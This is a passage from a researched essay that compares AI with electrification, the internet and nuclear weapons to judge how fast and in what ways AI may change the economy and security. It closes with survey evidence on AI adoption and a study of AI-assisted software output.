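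For about three decades, American manufacturers' productivity, measured as output relative to the labour and capital they used, had grown by less than 1% a year. According to David and Wright, it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Electrification, the best-known precedent for gradual change, therefore included a decade of rapid change across almost all of American manufacturing.

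Simple arithmetic helps explain both the wait and the surge. Suppose that electric production costs 20% less than steam. When electricity's share of production doubles from 2% to 4%, average costs across the industry fall by only 0.4%. When its share grows by a third, from 45% to 60%, average costs fall by about 3%. David concludes that productivity gains should not be largest at the start, even though a technology is likely to be spreading fastest then. The use of AI could therefore grow rapidly at first with almost no visible effect on the economy, and the lack of an effect would be weak evidence about what will happen later.

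The surge depended on more than electric motors. Power became substantially cheaper only after 1914–17, when large regional companies, largely free of town government control, came to dominate the supply. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and Congress kept it low with new laws in the early 1920s. By then industrial workers' hourly pay, relative to general prices, was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more carefully just as new factories made this easier. An engineer in 1900 might have foreseen the single-storey factory, but to predict when the surge would come, he would also have needed to know about the war and the immigration laws.

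Steam was slow for other reasons. Crafts, an economic historian, found that it did little for British productivity before 1830. He attributes this to early engines burning too much coal to be worth using outside a few industries such as mining and cotton, according to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021). IMF (2025) adds that these industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its overall growth much. AI's errors limit where it is worth using today, much as coal consumption limited steam.

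David also warned against reading too much into parallels between the two technologies. He found that small electric motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and that computers' share of the services firms got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. He thought such matches were more likely than not to be coincidences, and that nobody could infer the computer's future path from the motor's. His caution was justified, because American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but slowed again after about ten years, whereas the surge of the 1920s opened a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

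### Forecasts about the internet

Economists understood a good deal about the internet early on. In their late-1990s book *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian explained that information is expensive to produce but very cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price down towards almost nothing. Encyclopaedia Britannica had been selling printed sets for about $1,600 when Microsoft released an encyclopaedia on disc for about $50. The same reasoning suggested that shops and advertisers would move online, where they could reach customers more cheaply.

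Shoppers moved online slowly. The US Census Bureau put online sales at less than 1% of American retail at the end of 1999, under 5% in 2010 and about 16% in 2024. Advertisers moved faster and further. US internet advertising revenue rose from about $8 billion in 2000 to about $225 billion in 2023, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau.

In "The Internet? Bah!", published in Newsweek on 27 February 1995 (Poynter, 2015), the astronomer Clifford Stoll called it "baloney" that business would shift from offices and malls to networks, and he mocked the idea that people would soon buy books online. He noted that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and that there was no trustworthy way to send money over it. These were sensible observations in early 1995, but Stoll treated the lack of secure payment as a permanent obstacle. Amazon began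 selling books online that July, and companies worked out secure payment because doing so was so profitable.

Paul Krugman wrongly predicted that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Snopes traced the prediction to his article "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong", published in the magazine Red Herring on 10 June 1998, in which he argued that economists tend to overestimate the effect of future technologies. He expected growth to slow because of a flaw he saw in Metcalfe's law, by which the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, but Krugman thought most of those pairs would have nothing to say to each other.

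By 2005 about a billion people were online. Krugman was probably right that most pairs of users have nothing to say to each other, but people also went online to search, shop and watch, which doesn't require users to talk to each other. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of his forecast, and the slowdown in productivity growth after the mid-2000s lends that defence some support. Econlib (2014), however, quotes Krugman as saying that he had been wrong to be sceptical about a coming productivity boom.

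Investors soon erred in the opposite direction. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, closed at a peak of 5,048 on 10 March 2000. It had lost 78% of its value by October 2002 and took 15 years to recover. Pets.com sold shares to the public in February 2000 and closed that November. Selling pet food online later became a large business, but Pets.com's shareholders did not benefit. David calls this kind of error "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because enthusiasts see the distant future more clearly than the obstacles just in front of them.

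Krugman went wrong about the internet by applying the rule that people overrate new technology, though the investors also made a mistake by ignoring it. Hanson applies much the same rule to AI. He can fairly say that it worked for the pace of online shopping, but it led Krugman to underestimate how large the internet would become.

### From classified advertisements to elections

None of these forecasts covered the internet's effects on local politics. One chain of effects began with classified advertisements, such as those for used cars and flats to let.

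American newspapers could sell copies cheaply because advertisers paid for much of the reporting. In 2000, classified ads alone brought them about $19.6 billion, according to the Newspaper Association of America. Craigslist, which began in San Francisco in 1995, let people post most classified ads for free. When people chose it over the local paper, that was ordinary substitution, which an economist could have predicted from the prices.

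In *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu measured how Craigslist affected newspapers, using the fact that it reached different places at different times. Newspapers that relied more on classified ads had to cut their classified rates more. These newspapers also raised their subscription prices and lost circulation. Their rates for larger display ads fell too, which makes sense because those advertisers were paying to reach readers. Seamans and Zhu estimate that classified advertisers saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

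The industry's overall decline was much larger. Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $8.8 billion in 2020. Newspapers' newsroom employment fell from about 71,000 people in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020. Craigslist was only one cause. Google and Facebook took other kinds of advertising, and the 2008 recession hurt papers badly.

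*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) estimates Craigslist's effect by following its arrival in American counties between 1995 and 2009 and comparing papers that had relied heavily on classified advertisements with papers that had not. After Craigslist arrived, the more reliant papers cut more newsroom staff, especially editors who covered politics. These papers then printed less political news and lost readers, who did not compensate by getting more news elsewhere. Voting became more partisan, and ideologically extreme candidates for Congress ran and won more often. The evidence is stronger for the staff cuts than for the elections, because many other things affect how people vote.

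The media theorist Marshall McLuhan foresaw the middle of this chain in *Understanding Media* (1964). He called classified advertisements the bedrock of the press and warned that newspapers would fold if people found another easy source of the same information. He knew nothing of the internet, so this was a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, and a good one. The best-known warnings about the civic effects came much later. The sociologist Paul Starr predicted more corruption in a 2009 essay for The New Republic, when newspapers had already been losing revenue for several years. A VoxEU column notes that by 2016 American regulators were also concerned that papers' financial trouble threatened the quality and variety of reporting.

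Someone followed an understandable incentive at almost every step. Sellers wanted free advertisements, and owners with less revenue wanted lower costs. A forecaster in 1995 who was 80% sure of each of four steps, given the one before, should have been only about 41% sure that all four would happen. She would also have needed to know how newspapers paid for reporting, which staff editors would cut first and how voters behave when they read less local news, and she could have learned very little of this from prices.

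She could have made some progress by asking what else the revenue from classified advertisements paid for. A similar question is useful for AI. For example, a law firm that gives routine work to an AI system may save money at once, but that work also trained the junior lawyers who would later handle its difficult cases.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Social media took some of the attention that newspapers lost, and its owners' incentives were clear. Facebook sells advertising, so it profits when people spend more time on the site. But we cannot tell from this incentive whether that time makes them happier, better informed or more hostile to their political opponents.

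Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to quit Facebook for four weeks, ending just after the November 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to deactivate their accounts for $102 or to carry on as usual.

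Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time online overall. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Their political views became 0.16 standard deviations less polarised, but their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook's mobile app about a fifth less than the other group.

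Because the researchers assigned people at random, these differences are good evidence of cause and effect. The results also suggest that what people will pay for a product can be a poor guide to how it affects them. Leaving Facebook made people slightly happier on average, but after a month away the typical participant still wanted about $100 to stay off it for another four weeks.

The result on polarisation is less certain. In a later experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election, Allcott and a larger team found no significant effect on it. Neither experiment could measure how social media affects a whole country, because people who left Facebook still lived among friends, journalists and politicians who used it. If everyone left together, all of them might behave differently. Facebook's political effects therefore remained in dispute even after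 good experiments more than a decade after its launch, and a forecaster in 2004 would have had no such experiments.

### Which delays AI can avoid

McAfee argues that AI will spread faster because it comes over the internet, and this does remove one cause of delay. Factory owners waited decades for cheap, reliable power, while anyone with a phone can already use a chatbot. But people could also reach the early internet through their existing telephone lines, and online shops still had under 5% of American retail sales 15 years after Amazon opened.

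In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the availability of a technology is different from its use. Even if generative AI has gained users faster than the personal computer did, that does not show how much they rely on it. Factories that adopted electricity also needed new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers, which managers could develop only by trial and error in each industry. Managers can shorten part of this process by ordering their staff to use AI. Vinsel observes in his newsletter How to Think About Technology that in such cases it is really the managers who adopt it. An order can quickly change what staff do, but managers still have to find out which reorganisation will work.

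Crafts expects a delay with AI too, but a shorter one than with steam or electricity. He argues that more research, stronger science and better capital markets have made rich countries better at exploiting inventions, and that machine-learning systems improve with use. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) also describes the Industrial Revolution as the invention of a new method of invention, which raised growth in the long run rather than at once. AI might do something similar if it makes research more productive.

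The strongest reason to expect AI to differ is that it can do cognitive work, including some of the work of reorganising. Engineers had to work out where to put the machines in an electric factory. An AI system can already write software and draft a new procedure, and a more capable one might plan most of a firm's reorganisation. People would still have to agree on who loses a job and who answers for mistakes. But the speed of change may not depend on existing firms. In the 1920s the largest gains came from new factories, where owners did not have to work around old shafts and walls, and the AI-founded companies that Byrnes imagines would have the same advantage.

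Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies have usually changed societies very gradually and in stages, but thinks AI could also be revolutionary if it eventually replaces human workers. In that case, electricity and the internet would be poor guides to how quickly AI would change society, because people had to do the reorganising that both technologies required.

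## What nuclear weapons show

Nuclear weapons are a good test of how much a forecaster can learn from markets, because they changed relations between countries within a few years without any commercial demand. Electricity and the internet spread because people and firms bought them, so an observer could learn something about their future from prices and sales.

### From moonshine to the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who looked to atoms for power were talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal". Within that limit he was right, though writers often cite the remark as a blunder. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit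 a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter from a particle accelerator. Rutherford was wrong to add that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he thought of a way round the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, whose neutrons could split four, then eight. About 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take roughly a millionth of a second.

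Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, and his first guess, beryllium, was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to have somebody test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but couldn't. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. At the time, people bought radioactive materials mainly to treat cancer and make watch dials glow, so an economist could not have learned anything about bombs even by studying that market closely.

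Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. Scientists had speculated about atomic energy for four decades, but Badash and colleagues write that the discovery still came as a shock, and that nuclear physicists in 1939 assumed that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that Enrico Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote when people might die of it.

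Fermi himself ran the first self-sustaining reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. This was only nine years after Rutherford's speech, as Wattenberg (1993) points out in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August.

The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time, and the government was its only customer. The chemical company DuPont built the main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Profit therefore explains very little about why the bomb was built. Fear explains more, because American officials thought Germany might build one first. But in 1937 the same fear could only have led them to buy more aircraft and ships. It became a reason to build an atomic bomb once physicists had discovered fission, which nobody could have predicted from what governments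 wanted.

The people who came closest to foreseeing the bomb reasoned from physics. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. But Wells set his atomic war in 1956, and another chemist wondered in 1900 whether radium would light people's bicycles. They knew from physics that the energy existed, but not whether anyone could release it or when.

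### A jump that prices did not register

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has tried to measure how suddenly nuclear weapons increased explosive power. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the power of equal weights of explosive, with TNT as the unit. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by 1940. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960.

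AI Impacts converted the first jump into years by assuming that explosives had improved at a constant percentage rate since gunpowder. At that rate, it would have taken about 7,000 years to produce the Nagasaki bomb. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Gunpowder is about half as powerful as TNT, so the best explosive improved a little less than fourfold in the eleven centuries before 1942, doubling about every 600 years. The Nagasaki bomb was just over eleven doublings beyond that. When AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend, or left out gunpowder, it still got more than 3,000 years.

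The 4,500-fold improvement is more informative than the figure in years, which depends heavily on how slow the earlier progress was. A new chemical explosive only twice as powerful as the old ones would have counted as a jump of 600 years, and few people outside the army would have noticed it.

In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs that existed by the end of the 1946 tests raises the figure to $111,000. The estimates rest on little data, and the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Even so, an economist who tracked the price of explosive power would probably have recorded no progress in 1945.

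*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at the cost of killing people instead. By that measure, the nuclear bombs made during the war cost about as much as firebombing, even including development costs, and by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper. They were also much easier to deliver, since one aircraft could now destroy a city. That mattered a great deal to governments, but the price of a ton of explosive did not reflect it.

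Hanson measures AI by the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people. This measure could miss a change in the same way, because a government that wants an AI system for sabotage or war isn't comparing it with paid workers. The measure is still sensible for AI in offices and shops.

Grace notes that writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons, including Yudkowsky, are often thinking of another jump, the one inside a reactor. That jump depends on the average number of further fissions each fission causes. At 0.99 the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 it grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 generations. Adding a little uranium can therefore turn an almost inert pile into a violently active one. People who expect recursive self-improvement think AI research could cross a similar threshold.

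But Fermi crossed his threshold safely. He had calculated roughly where it was, approached it in small steps and measured the reaction after each one. A few of the neutrons also appear several seconds late, which gives operators time to react. A sharp threshold is much less dangerous when people know where it is. For AI, the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues are still too rough to show which side of the threshold the laboratories are on.

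### Electricity too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected famine to end and people to live much longer.

Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss secretly meant fusion, the process that powers the sun, because his agency had a classified fusion programme. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. When reporters asked him a few days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it.

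Electricity companies didn't believe him. The president of one in Cleveland called the idea a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel lowers it by a fifth, and the customer still has to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. Similarly, even a free AI model would hardly have lowered the insurance office's costs.

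The companies were right. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026) reports that reactors produced more electricity in 2025 than ever before, but only about 9% of the world's supply. Brinkman's *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline* (2025), written for an anti-nuclear campaign group, reports that this share peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and that solar and wind power are now much cheaper than nuclear. Construction costs are the main problem. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion, and started up about seven years late.

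Ordinary cost accounting was therefore a better guide to the commercial future of nuclear energy than a well-informed enthusiast's prediction. The same companies' accounts contained no information about how many countries would build bombs.

### Kennedy's fifteen or twenty nuclear powers

In March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) replied that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

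By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built one without announcing a test. Today nine states have about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Kennedy qualified this forecast, which people often cite as a failed one, with the words "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a treaty, and that August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one that banned all tests except those underground. Most other countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent what he predicted, so it is hard to judge how accurate the forecast was.

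Besides supporting treaties, the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These decisions count against Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's rule that people cannot forgo a technology with overwhelming military advantages. Humanity as a whole did not forgo nuclear weapons, but dozens of countries that could have afforded them did. There are nine nuclear powers, far fewer than someone would have predicted if they knew only that bombs made a country safer from attack.

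Deterrence is a better explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A government that expects a nuclear attack in return has a strong reason not to launch one. Deterrence may also have encouraged restraint in smaller conflicts. SIPRI notes that India and Pakistan both took steps to avoid escalation when they fought in May 2025, although it thinks such conflicts also cast doubt on the logic of deterrence.

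Luck mattered as well. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system showed the United States launching one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he didn't trust the new system and thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Petrov couldn't have launched a strike, and his superiors might have waited in any case, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But Soviet leaders were unusually nervous that month, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

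Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed, because there has been only one Cold War. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years. At 3% a year, the chance would have been about 8%. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is consistent with both a safe system and a moderately dangerous one that has been lucky so far. SIPRI also thinks the system is weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and three review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a row have ended without an agreed document.

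### How far AI resembles the bomb

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials now regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. Like any historical analogy, this one can show that something is possible but not how likely it is.

The nuclear comparison is most convincing for AI sold to governments, especially military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their essay. They expect the market to reject badly controlled AI, and OpenAI did have commercial reasons for its pauses in 2026. But an army that fears a rival may accept a system that no insurer would buy. It has no customers to lose, and it may value the system for the damage it can do. The nuclear case also shows that a capability can arrive suddenly after decades of talk, and that it may surprise even experts in the field.

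In most other respects AI has developed very differently. The Manhattan Project was secret, and nearly everyone outside it learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. Hundreds of millions of people use AI. Companies fund its development from revenue and from investors who expect more revenue later. Outsiders can see what customers buy, complain about and stop using. Economic evidence is therefore much more useful for AI than it was for nuclear energy in 1940, although it covers commercial products far better than military projects or models that laboratories keep for their own use.

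AI also lacks an equivalent of enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb, and a country needs large, specialised plants to concentrate it. Inspectors can look for those plants and account for the material. International inspectors treat highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a weapon, and better engineering cannot reduce that to a few grams.

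Advanced chips are the closest parallel. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and the United States has restricted sales of the chips to China since 2022. But the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. A thief could also copy a finished model, since it is a computer file. Chip controls may keep a country behind the leaders for a long time, because the leaders benefit from better algorithms too, but the controls can't permanently keep that country from reaching today's level.

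### Restricting AI or preparing for harm

The disagreement about the analogy has practical consequences. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, borrow heavily from nuclear policy. They propose keeping advanced chips and the files of powerful models away from terrorists and other dangerous users, as governments do with the materials for nuclear bombs. They also describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which fear of sabotage would discourage countries from trying to gain overwhelming power through AI. Rivals would sabotage any such project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres.

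This differs from nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable and even a test leaves traces. In 1949, American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days. A training run that is about to produce a dangerous system may look much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot. A government could therefore attack too early, or wait until sabotage was useless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that espionage would reveal a good deal, and that countries could agree in advance on what would count as a threat. Both would help, but neither would give as clear a signal as an explosion.

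In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation for AI, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful systems. These limits include export controls, compulsory licences and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that the cost of training is small for a government. As that cost falls, officials would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits, and criminals would ignore the licences.

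They also think that successfully keeping AI in a few hands would create new dangers. If a few companies supplied everyone, their customers would all be exposed to the same flaws, as Microsoft Windows users were when computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have enough access to study the safety of the most powerful models. And a society that relied on this restriction would be badly prepared if a model leaked.

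Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, which includes preparing for harm in advance. Some of their proposals should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reports and better tools for people who defend computer networks. They also want more competition and more open models, but they admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They don't think a compromise can remove this conflict, since a policy that protects people from one danger may expose them to another. They recommend going ahead cautiously with open models and being ready to change course.

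Nuclear history should worry both sides. Non-proliferation worked much better than Kennedy feared, even though many experts had thought the spread of the bomb unstoppable. But it worked partly because inspectors could look for a scarce material, and AI may have no equivalent. Resilience would still have been a poor substitute. No hospital system could have coped with a large nuclear war, so preventing one was far more important.

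The better policy for AI therefore depends on the harm. Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that finds flaws currently helps defenders more than attackers. That favours giving defenders wide access. An engineered disease, however, could spread faster than doctors could respond. For this threat, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to restrict dangerous materials and laboratory equipment, which they argue works against terrorists with or without AI. This is also a kind of non-proliferation, and it shares the advantage that made nuclear controls workable, which is that inspectors can find and count physical supplies much more easily than copies of a file.

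## Adoption, productivity and employment so far

The boring-capitalism view predicts that AI will spread unevenly and affect output and employment slowly. ChatGPT has been available for about four years, long enough for researchers to check this prediction against surveys, code repositories and payroll records. But the surveys give widely different estimates of how many firms use AI.

### How many firms use AI

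The longest series on AI adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Two years later, nearly 10% did. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions" instead, and the figure rose to about 18%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the figure for manufacturers more than doubled from the old series to the new one, presumably because a factory that used AI only for its advertising could now answer yes.

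Adoption has grown steadily but modestly since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to early May. The share had reached about 22% by July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If adoption kept rising at four points every eight months, or about six points a year, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. That would be much faster than the electrification of factories, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because David measured how much of the machinery ran on electricity, whereas the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI at all in the previous two weeks.

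Firms have become quite good at predicting their own adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they did six months later. In late 2023, firms overestimated the growth in AI use by about a factor of two. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The paper also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. This is a small but direct test of whether incentives predict effects, and it suggests that firms can predict whether they will use AI much better than they can predict what will result from it.

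### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys from around the same time produced far higher figures than the Census Bureau's 18%.

| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms that use AI in any function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
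| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who used it daily in the past week | 12% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workforce at firms that use language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workforce at firms that use any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the main reason is that the surveys sample different things. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a count of firms is mostly a count of tiny businesses. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most.

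Weighting by employment can explain only part of the gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's answers this way, the adoption figure rose from 18% to 32%, still less than half of the 78% that senior executives reported in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as use. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

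The wording of a question can even create an apparent slump. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old Census question to estimate that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". Within weeks, the broader question produced the 32% figure. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individual workers, recorded its fastest growth in AI use at work in the same quarter that business adoption seemed to have stalled.

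Surveys by business groups report even higher adoption rates. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of 66% for small firms. A Goldman Sachs survey from October 2026 found 86% adoption among 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small-business owners, who are not typical of owners in general. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

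The Goldman Sachs survey somewhat supports the insurance example's prediction that firms will first automate tasks where mistakes cost little. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of AI users who used it to write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%, while the share who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42%. A clumsy advertisement usually costs a small business less than a wrong cash-flow forecast. But the models also got better at arithmetic over those two years, which would have had the same effect.

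### Users and hours

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer. They discuss a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, so by that count AI spread more than twice as fast. But an IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, so buyers probably meant to use it a good deal, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. The same study estimated that generative AI accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, measured by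 hours of use, AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

More recent evidence on hours points the same way. A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that they personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, 28% did not use it at all. Average use had grown by about half in less than a year. At that pace, it would reach 40 hours a week in about eight years. Executives are unlikely to want to use AI that much, but the calculation shows how quickly their use could become substantial.

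### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues review before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

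The company hit its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things at the company changed too, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This reduced the estimated gain to 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, but they acknowledge that the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

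The order to double output had little effect by itself. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew with use until those with nine months' experience produced about twice as much as before. With AI, output rose by 44% in repositories (collections of project code) created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This resembles the history of electric factories, where the largest gains came in new buildings, although the newer code also used more modern programming languages.

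As the amount of code grew, checking became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers filled the gap. Checking is expensive, as in the insurance example, so firms have a strong incentive to cut it. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hidden flaw can take much longer than a few months to cause trouble.

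This company was also close to a best case. It sold software with AI features, let staff use AI tools without a spending limit, and had plenty of new code. He and his colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

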